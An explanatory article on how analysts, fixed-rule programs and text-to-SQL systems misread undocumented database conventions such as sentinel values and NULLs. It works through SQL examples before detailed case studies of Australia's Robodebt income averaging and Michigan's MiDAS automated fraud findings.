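# How AI systems and analysts misread unfamiliar databases

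## How databases record what is missing, and how readers go wrong

A database is an organised store of records that a computer can search. Most government and company databases are relational, which means they hold records in tables. A table of benefit claims, for example, has a row for each claim and a column for each detail the agency keeps about it, such as a claim number, a date of birth and a status. The schema lists the database's tables and columns, with their names and types (a column's type fixes whether it holds numbers, dates or text). It shows that the claims table has a text column named `status`, but not what the entries in that column mean. That explanation belongs in a data dictionary, which documents each column and coded value.

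To get anything out, people write queries in SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The query

```
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM claims WHERE status = 'open'
```

counts the rows in the claims table whose status is "open". The part after WHERE is a filter, and a good many mistakes happen there.

The schema and data dictionary rarely cover everything. Staff at an agency may know that claims from before 1998 have no status because the column did not exist then, or that a birth date of 1 January 1900 means that nobody asked. Such a rule is an undocumented convention if the people who keep the data follow it but have not written it anywhere in the database. A newcomer who doesn't know the rule can write a valid query that runs normally and gives a wrong result without warning, which is called a silent error.

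The newcomer may be an analyst, a programmer who writes a fixed rule that runs on millions of records, or, increasingly, a language model. A text-to-SQL system translates a plain-language question into SQL, and a data agent is a language model that writes and runs code in several steps to answer a question about data. Fixed rules and human analysts produced the best-known government errors of this kind, without any language model. They resemble AI systems in just one way, which is that both work from columns whose meaning is known only to other people.

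### Where the unwritten rules come from

*Metadata Reconstruction from Values Alone* (Helwig, 2026) describes the data warehouses of large organisations, which gather records from many working systems, as having built up over decades. Cryptic column names sit beside well-documented ones, several columns hold the same business concept in conflicting senses, and the documentation is "partial, stale, or internally contradictory". Mergers make this worse. If one agency used 9 for "refused" and another used 9 for "nine or more", the combined column contains both meanings, and only someone who remembers the merger can tell them apart.

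Mandatory fields can also lead people to enter false values. If a column has a NOT NULL rule, the database rejects any row that leaves it empty. *A Catalog of Data Errors* (Bhadauria, Harmouch and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a middle-name column with this rule. Some people have no middle name, so whoever enters their details has to type something else. In another example, a new employee has not yet supplied a tax number, so the record contains 12 345 678 901, which has the right form and satisfies the rule. Staff who do this are usually just trying to get on with their work. *FAHES* (Qahtan, Elmagarmid and colleagues, 2018), which describes a program for finding such entries, mentions a hospital that has to open a patient's record before the insurance policy number arrives. It also mentions cases where the system's own checks reject the true value and accept only a false one.

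People filling in forms also submit valid-looking values in place of missing answers. *Cleaning Disguised Missing Data* (Hua and Pei, 2007) describes a frequent-flyer form that defaults to "male", so everyone who skips the question is recorded as male. When a form requires a birth date, people who don't want to give theirs often choose 1 January because it comes first in both the day and month menus.

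Storage was once expensive, and older systems often gave each column a fixed width. An age column two digits wide has no room for the word "unknown", so its designers had to use one of the numbers from 0 to 99 to mean that instead.

### Sentinel values

That number is a sentinel value: an ordinary-looking value, such as 99 or a birth date of 1 January 1900, that stands for "unknown", "refused" or "not applicable". Four people aged 34, 41, 29 and 52 have a mean age of 39. Add a fifth person whose age the clerk entered as 99 for "unknown", and the mean becomes 51. Nothing about 51 looks wrong. Had the office used 999 instead, the mean would be 231, and somebody would have gone to look for the cause. The bigger code distorts the arithmetic far more and is much the safer of the two. (An empty field would have been safer still, since SQL's averaging function skips absent values and would have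 returned 39.)

Database researchers use a wider term, disguised missing value, for any entry that looks legitimate but stands in for a missing value, whether it is an agreed code or something one person made up. Bhadauria and colleagues restrict the term to values inside the column's permitted range, so in a column of ages it would cover 99 but not 999, which a range check would catch. They add that a disguised value can be impossible to detect when it occurs only a few times and fits the distribution of the real values.

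Disguised missing values are common. Qahtan and colleagues checked 100 randomly chosen tables by hand, from sources including the American and British governments' open-data sites, and found them in more than half. A diabetes table had blood pressures of 0. A table of adverse drug events from the US Food and Drug Administration had event dates of 1 January 2001 and 1 January 2003, which are valid dates. British road-accident data had −1 for the type of junction control. Experts also miss disguised values. Hua and Pei found them in the Pima Indians Diabetes database, a standard training set in machine learning, and noted that many earlier studies had used it assuming that nothing was missing.

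A program can find some of these disguised missing values without knowing the subject. Out-of-range and badly formed values are easy to find. For disguises that look normal, Hua and Pei treat a value as suspect if its rows contain a large group that resembles the whole table. For example, men and women in a customer table tend to differ in other columns too, such as what they buy. The people who skip the gender question are a mixture of both, so if they are all recorded as "male", the "male" rows will contain such a group. A suspect value can still be real. Hua and Pei note that many people file their tax returns on the last day, so that day's returns look like a sample of all returns even though the date is correct. A person who knows the data therefore has to check the values the method flags.

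### NULL and the third truth value

NULL is the database's own marker for an absent value. It distorts averages less than a sentinel does, but it doesn't record why the value is absent. In *Troubles with Nulls, Views from the Users*, Toussaint, Guagliardo and colleagues (2022) surveyed 175 people who work with databases, about three quarters of them practitioners. More than 80 percent encountered NULL often or regularly. Nearly all accepted that it can mean "not applicable", but only a quarter thought this was its only meaning, and a majority thought it could also mean the value is unknown. In *Time to Move on*, Aref, Libkin and Martens (2026) list other common uses, including dirty data and a known value that somebody preferred not to record, for instance because it was confidential.

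A blank can be an answer. *Data Smells in Public Datasets* (2022) describes a column in which some rows contained "Y" and the rest were blank, evidently meaning "no". An analyst who followed the common practice of filling blanks with the column's most frequent value would have changed every "no" to a "yes". The opposite mistake is to treat missing information as a fact. If a date-of-death field is empty, nobody has entered a death, but the person may still have died. Claims made in 2025 about impossibly old people in American Social Security records depended on treating missing death dates as evidence that people were alive.

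NULL also changes how queries behave. Suppose an office has 100 cases, of which 60 are "closed", 25 are "open" and 15 have a NULL status. A manager asks how many cases are not closed, and an analyst writes `WHERE status <> 'closed'` (`<>` means "not equal to"). The query returns the 25 open cases but omits the 15 with a NULL status.

The cause is a rule that most people do not expect. An ordinary comparison with NULL yields "unknown" instead of true or false, according to *Comparison Functions and Operators* in the manual for PostgreSQL, a widely used database system. Both `7 = NULL` and `7 <> NULL` are therefore unknown. A WHERE filter keeps only the rows for which the condition is true, so rows with a NULL status are missing from both the query for closed rows and the query for rows that are not closed. Of 100 rows, the two queries return 60 and 25, and no error message accounts for the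 other 15. Rephrasing the filter as `NOT (status = 'closed')` does not help, because the negation of "unknown" is also "unknown" in SQL's three-valued logic, which *No More Nulls!* (2023) describes briefly.

An analyst can include the blank rows with the filter `status IS DISTINCT FROM 'closed'`, which treats NULL like any other value and returns 40 rows, while `status IS NULL` returns only the 15 blank ones. Which number the manager wanted depends on what a blank means. If it marks a new case that nobody has assessed yet, the answer is 40. If it marks an old case that staff closed before the column existed, the answer is 25, which the naive query returned only by luck.

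Aref and colleagues run three queries that each appear to ask for the entries in one list that are absent from another. When the lists contain NULLs, one query returns no rows, one returns a single row and one returns two. They conclude that query languages should drop both NULL and three-valued logic. They have a fair case against three-valued logic, because ordinary true-or-false logic can express the same queries and gives the same results on all but one query in two standard benchmark collections.

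Removing NULL would not fully prevent misreading. One alternative design splits up each table so that a missing value becomes a missing row. An older proposal, by Chris Date and Hugh Darwen, can fill the gap with an explicit default value. Both would simplify the logic, but neither records why a value is missing, and an undocumented default is just another sentinel value.

### Why the reason matters

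The reason values are missing determines what one can infer from those that remain. The standard classification goes back to Donald Rubin in 1976, and the textbook chapter *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* explains it with a weighing scale. If the scale's batteries run out now and then, every object has the same chance of going unweighed, and the data are missing completely at random. If the scale fails more often on soft surfaces than on hard ones, and someone has recorded the surface each time, the data are missing at random. The name is misleading because the gaps do follow a pattern, which the recorded information explains. If the scale fails more often for heavy objects, the data are missing not at random, and the recorded weights are too low on average.

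In the office with 100 cases, 85 have a status, and 60 of those are closed, or about 71 percent. If the 15 blanks are random slips, 71 percent is a reasonable estimate for all 100. If clerks in one branch forget to fill in the column more often than those in other branches, an analyst can estimate the share for each branch and then combine the results. But if clerks leave the status blank when a case is in dispute, no calculation on this table can recover the true share, and the analyst can report only that between 60 and 75 percent of cases are closed. For this situation, the chapter recommends finding out more about why values are missing, or testing how much the result changes under different assumptions. According to the chapter, most simple repairs work only when values are missing completely at random, which is often unrealistic.

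### Absent rows, wrong periods and familiar words

A missing row is harder to notice than a blank value. In one example from Bhadauria and colleagues, a company buys a start-up that never kept training records and adds the new staff to its employee table. The training tables have no rows for them. At the end of the year, the new staff receive smaller bonuses regardless of their skills, because the company treats the missing records as a lack of training. Examining the training tables alone would not normally reveal the problem. Somebody has to compare them with an outside source, or at least have some idea of how many rows they should contain.

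Readers misinterpret totals when they assign them to the wrong period. A yearly income of 12,000 could belong to a person who earned 1,000 every month or to one who earned all of it by March. Dividing by twelve gives a monthly figure that may not match the person's income in any month. Australia's Robodebt scheme did much the same when it divided yearly income into fortnightly amounts.

A more ordinary mistake is to misread a name. One of Helwig's examples of a cryptic column name is `amt_minor`, in what appears to be a table of hotel reservations. A reader might take it to mean a small charge, but it more probably means an amount in minor currency units, such as cents. If so, anyone who adds up the column and reads the total as dollars will get a figure a hundred times too large. Readers can misread coded values in the same way, since a status of "inactive" could mean dead, dormant, or waiting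 for a signature.

### Why searches for anomalies go wrong

These misreadings do the most harm when somebody is looking for something rare, such as fraud, partly because of where people look. An analyst who sorts a table by age, oldest first, will see placeholder birth dates before any real ones, because a birth date in 1900 makes a person appear older than anyone alive.

Even a question that people answer correctly 99.9 percent of the time can produce a finding made entirely of errors. *The Perils of Cherry Picking Low Frequency Events in Large Sample Surveys*, by Ansolabehere, Luks and Schaffner, describes a hypothetical US survey of 19,500 citizens and 500 non-citizens. If one citizen in a thousand ticks the wrong box, about 19 citizens are recorded as non-citizens and make up 3.7 percent of that group of 519. If 70 percent of citizens vote and no non-citizens do, about 13 of those 19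 have voted. The analyst then finds 13 "non-citizen voters", a rate of 2.5 percent, when there are none. The opposite mistake moves perhaps one non-citizen into a group of more than 19,000, where nobody would notice.

A 2014 paper concluded from a large American survey, the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, that some non-citizens vote. Its critics' best evidence comes from people who answered the survey in both 2010 and 2012. Of the 85 who reported both times that they were not citizens, none had a confirmed vote in 2010, though a count of zero in so small a group is still compatible with a true rate of two or three percent. In *Learning from small subsamples without cherry picking*, Richman, Earnest and Chattha (2016) reject the critics' explanation that response error produced the result, and maintain that significant evidence of non-citizen voting remains after allowing for such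 error. Whoever is right, when the rare group is small enough, a tiny error rate in the large group can produce the whole result.

Data matching, which means comparing records about the same people from two sources to find discrepancies, has the same weakness on a larger scale. *One Person, One Vote* (Goel, Meredith and colleagues, 2017) reports more than two million cases in a national American voter file in which vote records from 2012 shared a first name, last name and date of birth. Counting every match as a double vote would greatly overstate the problem. In a large country many people share a name, and some of them also share a birthday. After allowing for coincidence, the team estimated that about 0.02 percent of votes were double votes, assuming the files were completely accurate. An audit of poll books suggested that they were not, and that recording errors might account for part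 of even that figure. Placeholder dates would add false matches, since any two people with the same name and an unknown birthday would match on all three fields.

*One Person, One Vote* (Morse, Goel and colleagues, 2020), the published version of the study, examined a proposal to act on such matches by deleting the older registration whenever two share a name and birth date. In the states where partial social security numbers made it possible to check the matches, the rule could impede about 300 legitimate votes for each double vote it prevented.

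### Confidence and declining to answer

A silent error gives no warning, so it matters whether the system that produced it can signal doubt. Calibration is the match between how confident a system is and how often it is right. A system that gives 100 answers, each with 90 percent confidence, is well calibrated if about 90 are correct and overconfident if only 60 are. Abstention means declining to answer because the grounds are too weak. Coverage is the share of questions that a system answers when it is allowed to abstain.

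When a text-to-SQL system can decline to answer, its accuracy means little without its coverage, the share of questions it answers. A system could reach perfect accuracy by answering one easy question out of 100 and declining the other 99. Suppose one system answers all 100 questions and gets 70 right, while a more cautious version answers 60 and gets 54 right. The cautious version has 60 percent coverage and 90 percent accuracy on the questions it answers. It gives fewer correct answers, but only 6 wrong ones instead of 30. Which system is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do and whether anybody would catch it.

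## Robodebt: annual income read as fortnightly income

Robodebt is the popular name for a debt-recovery scheme that the Australian government ran from 2015 to 2019 against current and former welfare recipients. A program compared their welfare records with their tax records, and a mismatch often led to a debt. The program followed fixed rules and did not use a language model. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the Federal Court judgment that approved the latest compensation, Beach (2026) put the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government collected some A$751 million from about 381,000 of them, an average of nearly A$2,000 each.

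### Two records of the same wages

Centrelink, which pays benefits on behalf of the Department of Human Services, calculates them by the fortnight. Recipients report their earnings for each fortnight, and the more they earned, the less they receive for that fortnight. Someone with irregular work can be entitled to a payment one fortnight, nothing the next, and a payment again the fortnight after. *Debt by design* (Whiteford, 2021), a study of how Robodebt came about, explains that governments wanted benefits to work this way to encourage people to take casual jobs. People whose earnings reduce their benefit to zero can stay in the system for up to six fortnights, so they don't have to reapply after a short job.

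Employers told the Australian tax office how much they had paid each worker and over what period, but they did not have to state the period more precisely than the financial year, which runs from 1 July to 30 June. The Royal Commission that investigated Robodebt in 2022 and 2023 pointed this out in the overview of its report, which *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces at length. An entry running from 1 July to 30 June could therefore mean that the person had worked all year or, like a sentinel value, only that the employer had not given exact dates.

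Tax and Centrelink records could disagree even when both were correct. Someone who worked from July to December and claimed a benefit from January had declared to Centrelink only what they earned while on the benefit, but the income in their tax record also included the wages from July to December. The difference between the two figures was not evidence of an overpayment.

Human Services had been matching its data with the tax office's for years (Whiteford dates the practice to 1991). Before Robodebt, staff used mismatches only to choose which files to investigate. They picked about 20,000 a year, those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. Before a debt was raised, a compliance officer checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not resolve the discrepancy, required the employer to supply detailed pay information.

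### From mismatch to debt

Robodebt largely removed that officer. The Royal Commission's overview describes the new procedure, which went like this:

1. Human Services obtained the income figures that employers had reported to the tax office, and a program compared them with what each recipient had declared.
2. Where the figures differed, the department wrote to the recipient and told them to go online and explain.
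3. If the recipient did not reply, gave details that failed to explain the difference, or agreed with the employer's figure, the program divided that figure evenly among the fortnights of the period under review.
4. The program treated the result as the person's income in each fortnight. If that income was too high for the benefit they had received, it counted an overpayment.
5. The department demanded the total, sometimes with a 10 percent penalty. It took the money from current benefits or tax refunds, or sent debt collectors.

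The department tried a manual version in 2015. The online version went into full operation in September 2016, and the number of letters rose from about 1,000 in the last part of the trial to 20,000 a week.

The first batch covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. The government expected the budget package that contained the scheme to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly from this measure. The Commission thought this expectation rested on a poor inference. Officials seem to have assumed that they could recover a lot of money from hundreds of thousands of unexamined mismatches. But a mismatch was not necessarily an overpayment, and staff had already worked through the most promising 20,000 or so files for each of those years, which had probably yielded most of the recoverable money.

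The program also made matching errors. When it failed to match slightly different names for the same employer in the two sources, it could count the same wages twice. Sometimes it deleted income that people had already declared.

### A false debt, worked through

For example, a person might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the financial year and then lose their job. For the other 13 fortnights, they receive a benefit and truthfully report zero income each fortnight. Their tax record shows A$26,000 for the year, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight over 26 fortnights.

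The size of the resulting debt depends on the income test, the rule that reduces a benefit as earnings rise. The real tests differ between payments and change over time, so this example uses an invented one with round numbers. The full benefit is A$500 a fortnight, and it falls by 50 cents for every dollar of earnings above A$100. Someone who earns A$1,000 in a fortnight therefore loses half of A$900, or A$450, and receives A$50.

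| Per fortnight | Fortnights 1–13 | Fortnights 14–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit received | none claimed | A$500 |
| Benefit recalculated from the average | none claimed | A$50 |
| False overpayment | none | A$450 |

The correct debt is zero, but over 13 fortnights the false overpayment comes to 13 × A$450 = A$5,850. A 10 percent penalty raises the demand to A$6,435, which is A$65 less than the total benefit the person received that year.

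If the employer had recorded that the job ended in December, the same program would have spread the A$26,000 over 13 fortnights. It would have found A$2,000 in each of them and nothing afterwards, and no debt would have followed. The whole A$5,850 comes from one imprecise date. This is a silent error. (Michigan's unemployment agency treated wages in a similar way.)

Whiteford writes that averaging works correctly only if a person receives exactly the same income every fortnight. Arithmetically, that is slightly too strict. If someone on benefit all year earns A$600 and A$1,000 in alternate fortnights, the true reductions under the invented test are A$250 and A$450. Averaging gives A$350 twice, so the yearly total is the same. The totals match only if the person claims throughout the period, always earns an amount in the range where the benefit falls at a steady rate, and has underpayments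 offset against overpayments. The exception does not cover anyone who worked for half the year and claimed for the other half.

Deanna Amato, whose court case ended the use of averaging, was in much the same position as the person in the example. She worked full-time for the first six months of the financial year, then stopped to study on a student benefit. Centrelink claimed she owed just over A$3,200 plus a 10 percent penalty, and she learned of the debt when her tax refund of about A$1,700 went towards paying it. After she went to court, Centrelink obtained information from her employers, roughly as its officers would have done under the old procedure, and the debt fell to A$1.48.

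### The reversed burden of proof

Australia's Social Security Act requires the government to prove that a debt exists, but under Robodebt, as Whiteford puts it, individuals essentially had to disprove one. Officers had previously used legal powers to get pay details from employers. Under the scheme, recipients had to find those details themselves, for jobs held up to five years earlier. At least when the scheme started, the department's website told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had since gone out of business, and some people did not want to tell a former boss that they had been on welfare.

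According to the Commission, department staff also left the compliance division's telephone number out of the letters to make people respond online.

Many recipients never responded. More than half of the reviews that produced a debt between 2016 and 2019 concerned people who no longer received any payment, and the department wrote to whatever address it still had on file. In the 2015 pilots only about 40 percent of people made contact, so officials could have foreseen that averaging would become the normal outcome. According to the department's own figures, by 27 January 2017 there were debts based on averaging for 99,404 people, 76 percent of those who had gone through the online system.

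A missing reply is as ambiguous as a blank in a table. The person might have moved house, misunderstood the letter, or thought their dealings with Centrelink were long over. Under Robodebt's rules, all of these had the same effect as agreement. Similarly, British tax officials later asked parents to prove that they still lived in the country because their return flights were missing from the records.

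Replying could be just as dangerous as not replying. Some people logged on, recognised the employer's name and the annual figure, and confirmed the figure because it was their correct income for the year. The program then treated that income as though they had earned it evenly across the year, and nobody had warned them of this. The debt notices did not explain the calculation either, so people could not see where the mistake was.

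### How many people had steady earnings

Peter Whiteford, a professor of public policy at the Australian National University, criticised averaging in a 2017 article. The Royal Commission later asked him to assess it formally. His *Report to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) addresses whether anybody could reasonably have treated averages as a measure of fortnightly income, and whether the problem could have been identified in 2015 from information available at the time.

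He used records that the Commission had received from the Department of Social Services, which sets welfare policy. They covered people who, between the financial years 2010–11 and 2018–19, received any of five payments: Newstart (the main unemployment benefit), Youth Allowance, Austudy (for students) and two parenting payments. People on these payments made up about 91 percent of the people Robodebt reviewed between 2016 and 2019. He measured how many of the people with income had a stable income over a financial year, and how far the other people's incomes varied from their own average.

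Very few of these recipients had stable incomes. His summary on Austaxpolicy, a website about tax and welfare policy, puts the share at below 3 percent for youth payments, around 5 percent for Newstart and Austudy, and between 5 and 10 percent for parenting payments. In most of these groups, more than 90 percent of the people whose income varied had periods when it was over A$100 a fortnight away from their average, and more than 80 percent had periods when it was over A$200 away.

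People also moved on and off benefits often. About 783,000 people were receiving Newstart at the start of the 2015–16 financial year, about 500,000 more joined during the year, and 325,000 left. Most unemployed people and students received payments for only part of a year, so the arithmetical exception described above did not apply to them.

These percentages describe everyone on the five payments who had income, but Robodebt selected only those whose tax total disagreed with what they had declared. Starting or leaving a job partway through the year can easily produce such a disagreement, so the people who received letters probably had less steady incomes than the group as a whole. If so, Whiteford's figures make the scheme look more accurate than it was.

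His answer to the question about 2015 relies only on data that was public at the time. The national statistics office had reported that about 53 percent of casual workers in 2014 had pay that varied between pay periods, and the proportion had been broadly stable since 2008.

### Warnings from inside the government

Officials knew about the problem before the scheme began. In late 2014, when Human Services first proposed it, lawyers at Social Services advised that the law required actual fortnightly income and that averaging might not comply. Separate policy advice said that a debt calculated by averaging could be wrong. Macdonald (2023), in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, lists many such warnings. In November 2014 David Mason of Social Services called the proposal "flawed" because the law assessed employment income by the fortnight. In January 2015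 another manager there told Human Services that the method was inaccurate and probably unlawful, and that it defeated the purpose of fortnightly assessment, which is to pay people when they most need the money.

A paper sent to two ministers in February 2015 said the law would have to change. The proposal drafted for Cabinet by 3 March said no legislation was needed. It avoided the legal difficulty by leaving out averaging and falsely saying that the way of assessing income would stay the same.

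Frontline staff saw the effects early. In 2016 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, complained that the department was asking staff "to ignore evidence that no debt exists". She wrote to the head of the department the following year, worried that others were misleading her about how much had changed.

The tax office took longer to object. Tyson Fawcett, who managed its data, told the Royal Commission that he was essentially unaware of how Human Services used the figures until the media began to report problems. The tax office raised concerns in December 2016. In July 2017 Fawcett emailed Human Services to ask for an urgent meeting, and told it to "cease and desist" using the data until it gave assurances about how it was using them. The New Daily's *ATO 'passive' in providing robodebt data* reports that he testified he was mostly worried about averaging, as best he could recall. Human Services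 agreed to work more closely with the tax office but replied that the government had asked for these measures and "this work needs to continue".

The data's custodians eventually explained to the department what the figures could not show. By then, letters had been going out at 20,000 a week for months, and the department already had the same objection in writing from its own side of government.

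Between April and September 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled in five cases that Centrelink could not enforce a debt based solely on annual income. Social Services, meanwhile, obtained a new opinion from one of its own lawyers that averaging was permissible "as a last resort". The opinion cited no legislation or case law. Officials gave it to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who was investigating the scheme, but did not at first hand over the contrary advice from 2014.

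Centrelink also avoided a court ruling for a while. In 2019 a former student, Masterton, challenged a debt of more than A$3,700. Within a week of the court filing, Centrelink cut the debt to around A$600. It then accepted that she owed nothing, so the judge had nothing to decide. In September 2019 the solicitor-general advised that averaged tax data "cannot, without more, support a conclusion" that someone had received too much. The government conceded Amato's case in November, and the Federal Court ruled debts based on averaging unlawful.

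### Ignorance and knowing misuse

Some of the people involved in Robodebt probably did misunderstand the data. Fawcett thought that Human Services may not have fully understood the limits of annual figures. The recipients who confirmed their yearly totals certainly did not know what would happen next. Officers had also used averaging before Robodebt, but in limited circumstances, often when the recipient agreed that the result matched their real income.

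The Royal Commission found much more than misunderstanding. The preface to its report describes "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis, according to a summary released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The Commission did not find it credible that anyone closely involved in the Cabinet proposal believed that averaging had been dropped or that the law no longer needed to change. It judged that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by early 2017 and that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised it then, but averaging continued until November 2019.

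Later findings about individuals are narrower. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* covers six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it. It found that Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, intentionally misled Social Services officers who were preparing the Cabinet proposal in 2015, and that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It classed both as serious corrupt conduct but referred neither for prosecution, because the admissible evidence could not establish an offence beyond reasonable doubt. It cleared the other four of corrupt conduct. Scott Morrison, who was social services minister in 2015 and later prime minister, disputes the Royal Commission's account of his role. *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison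 conduct* (Morrison, 2026) treats the new report as clearing him of misleading Cabinet.

The standard for corrupt conduct is strict, and the investigation dealt only with specific events in 2015, 2017 and 2018. A finding that somebody was not corrupt does not establish how much they knew about the data. The class action settled before a trial could test the claim that officials knew the scheme was unlawful or were recklessly indifferent to whether it was.

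Some of the 57 recommendations on the website of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) are meant to get information to the people who need it. Agencies would document every step of their data-matching programs, record the assumptions and data behind expected savings, and publish the rules of automated systems so that independent experts can examine them. These measures would help an agency that had misread a column, but would do less to stop officials who have read a correct warning from leaving it out of the next document. To address that, the Commission recommended that legal advice on whether a proposal needs new legislation go to Cabinet ministers with the proposal.

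### Compensation and inquiries in 2026

The first class action settlement, which the Federal Court approved in 2021, provided A$112 million on top of refunds and cancelled debts. The money was split among several hundred thousand people, and about 45 percent of recipients got less than A$100, according to government data that Aidone reported for SBS News. The Royal Commission then made thousands of documents public, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. Two members of the class action used them to seek an appeal against the settlement, and the government agreed to a new settlement.

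Justice Beach approved the settlement on 23 June 2026. The government will pay up to A$548.5 million more, of which A$475 million is for compensation and the rest for legal and administrative costs. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports about 125,000 registered claimants and a total cost to the government above A$2.4 billion. That total is about the sum of the A$1.763 billion in unlawful debts and the two settlements, so most of the "cost" is money the government had no right to.

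People from whom the government collected averaged debts can generally take a fixed A$1,750 without proving loss. Those who never repaid anything, and those whose properly recalculated debt was at least as large as what they had paid, can get A$1,000 if they show that the demand harmed them. Claimants may instead ask for an individual assessment, which can lead to much larger payments. Unlike the first settlement, this one also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, where a Robodebt had materially contributed to the death. Beach noted that there are many documented deaths connected to these debts.

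The litigation has not quite ended. The court awarded A$35 million from the compensation fund to the company that financed the case, and in August 2026 the company went to the appeals court (Caulfield, 2026, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*). In September parliament passed a law so that the compensation would not count as income for tax or benefits. Fixed payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027, according to *New robodebt class action settlement*, which Services Australia, the agency that replaced Human Services, updated on 21 October. Individually assessed payments should begin in mid-2028, more than eight years after the government stopped averaging.

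## Michigan's MiDAS: converted records and automatic fraud findings

Unemployment officials in the US state of Michigan also averaged wages, but unlike Robodebt, their program accused people of fraud. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, went live in October 2013, replacing a mainframe about 30 years old. Open Minds' *Audit Of Michigan Integrated Data Automated System* (2017) lists more accurate data among the aims of the change. Until August 2015, MiDAS could take a case from suspicion to the seizure of a tax refund without anyone at the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency looking at it. It followed fixed rules and did not use a language model.

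Undark's *Government’s Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* describes a 2011 state law that cut benefits from 26 weeks to 20 and set aside money for fraud-detection software. The contract to build MiDAS was worth more than $47 million. At about the time of the switch to MiDAS, the agency laid off hundreds of employees who had investigated fraud.

### How MiDAS decided that someone had committed fraud

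The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described the procedure in its *Opinion and Order Denying Motions*, a December 2020 ruling in a lawsuit over MiDAS. The program looked for discrepancies between employers' records and what claimants had said. When it found one, it sent the claimant a questionnaire by post or through an online account called MiWAM. Claimants had 14 days to reply on paper or 10 days to reply online. If no reply arrived in time, MiDAS recorded that the claimant had knowingly and intentionally misled the agency.

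Replying did not always prevent a fraud finding. MiDAS found intentional fraud whenever a claimant ticked certain multiple-choice answers, even if the claimant also indicated that any mistake was unintentional. The form let people add a statement and evidence, but its designers had chosen the multiple-choice format so that the program could process the answers.

Fraud requires intent, and a mismatch between two records can show at most that the agency paid too much. The court found that MiDAS had no programming that could establish whether anyone meant to mislead. In effect, the agency had no data on intent and assumed that people meant to mislead, which is the same mistake as filling a blank column with a default value. An unanswered letter led to a false debt in Michigan, as it did under Robodebt, but in Michigan it also led to a finding of dishonesty.

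The finding carried a penalty of two to four times the overpayment, depending on whether the overpayment reached $500. MiDAS sent the claimant a list of the sums due and two notices with the same title and form number but different contents. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, MiDAS sent a demand for the money with interest. If the claimant did not pay, the state took their tax refunds and then part of their wages.

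Khadija Cole, one of the people who sued, received benefits in the spring of 2014. MiDAS later concluded that she had earned exactly $733.45 in each of 13 weeks and that the agency had overpaid her by $362 a week. That came to $4,706, and a fourfold penalty added $18,824. Cole said she never received a questionnaire or a fraud notice and learned of the debt from a statement that came in the post in 2016. (She later admitted fraud in a judgment she agreed to during her bankruptcy.)

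### Wages spread over a quarter

Identical earnings for 13 weeks in a row are a sign of averaging. Employers often reported wages by quarter, but eligibility for benefits depends on weekly earnings. According to Undark, Kevin Grifka had earned $9,407.13 that year when he lost his job in early February 2015. The agency divided that amount by the 13 weeks in the quarter and claimed he had earned $723.62 every week, including those when he was out of work. Robodebt averaged income the same way, but over longer periods.

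CSG Government Solutions, a consulting firm that advised the agency and managed the MiDAS project, had recommended spreading earnings this way when the employer did not respond and the claimant gave no credible figures.

Averaging wages over a quarter is the best documented of MiDAS's technical faults, because the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency published a count. Its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) covers fraud findings in cases that the computer identified but staff also had some part in. By May 2017 the agency had overturned 6,872 of these findings, and 72 percent of the reversals, about 4,950, involved averaged wages. The US Department of Labor had disallowed the averaging by then. The agency reversed such a finding unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, which many employers were slow to do, so some of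 the reversals mean only that nobody could prove the original accusation.

### Records that MiDAS lost or could not read

There is a fair amount of evidence that records converted badly from the old mainframe, but it is weaker. It comes mainly from appeal decisions and internal reports that the Detroit Free Press obtained and described in an article, which Government Technology republished as *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*. Robert Kester, a landscaping worker, quit his job in August 2013 and told the agency so. MiDAS, which went live less than two months later, accused him of fraud anyway. At his hearing in April 2014, the agency's representative confirmed that he had accurately reported quitting and conceded that there was no fraud. The judge blamed "a glitch in the agency's new MiDAS system".

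A May 2014 report by CSG suggests how this could happen. Two staff members were working through earned-income cases converted from the old system. The suspicion attached to a claim carried over, but the source documents that might have explained it were often no longer available. By September 2014, old cases made up a third of the agency's workload. In one appeal, the agency could not reproduce its own June 2013 decision for the hearing because the decision came from its former system.

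Old records mattered so much because MiDAS reviewed old claims, some from 2007. Hyon Pak had answered three questionnaires in 2012, on forms that asked for handwritten replies. In December 2014 an employee typed his answers into MiDAS, and about four hours later the program closed the cases with findings of fraud. The agency eventually reversed the findings.

The agency would neither confirm nor deny a conversion problem. Its spokesman called it "a very technical question" and said most of the leadership had changed since then. The Free Press could not determine which records the fault had affected, so the number of false findings it caused is unknown.

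Scanned documents were a separate problem, since they affected evidence that people submitted after MiDAS was running. MiDAS could not read documents scanned into FileNet, the agency's document store. Because it treated a failure to reply as fraud, a reply it could not read was no better than none. Nathan Gazza faxed the agency a form that was stored in FileNet, and a judge reversed his fraud finding in January 2015 because MiDAS could not read such documents. CSG had reported in September 2014 that the scanning software was "not fully integrated with MiDAS".

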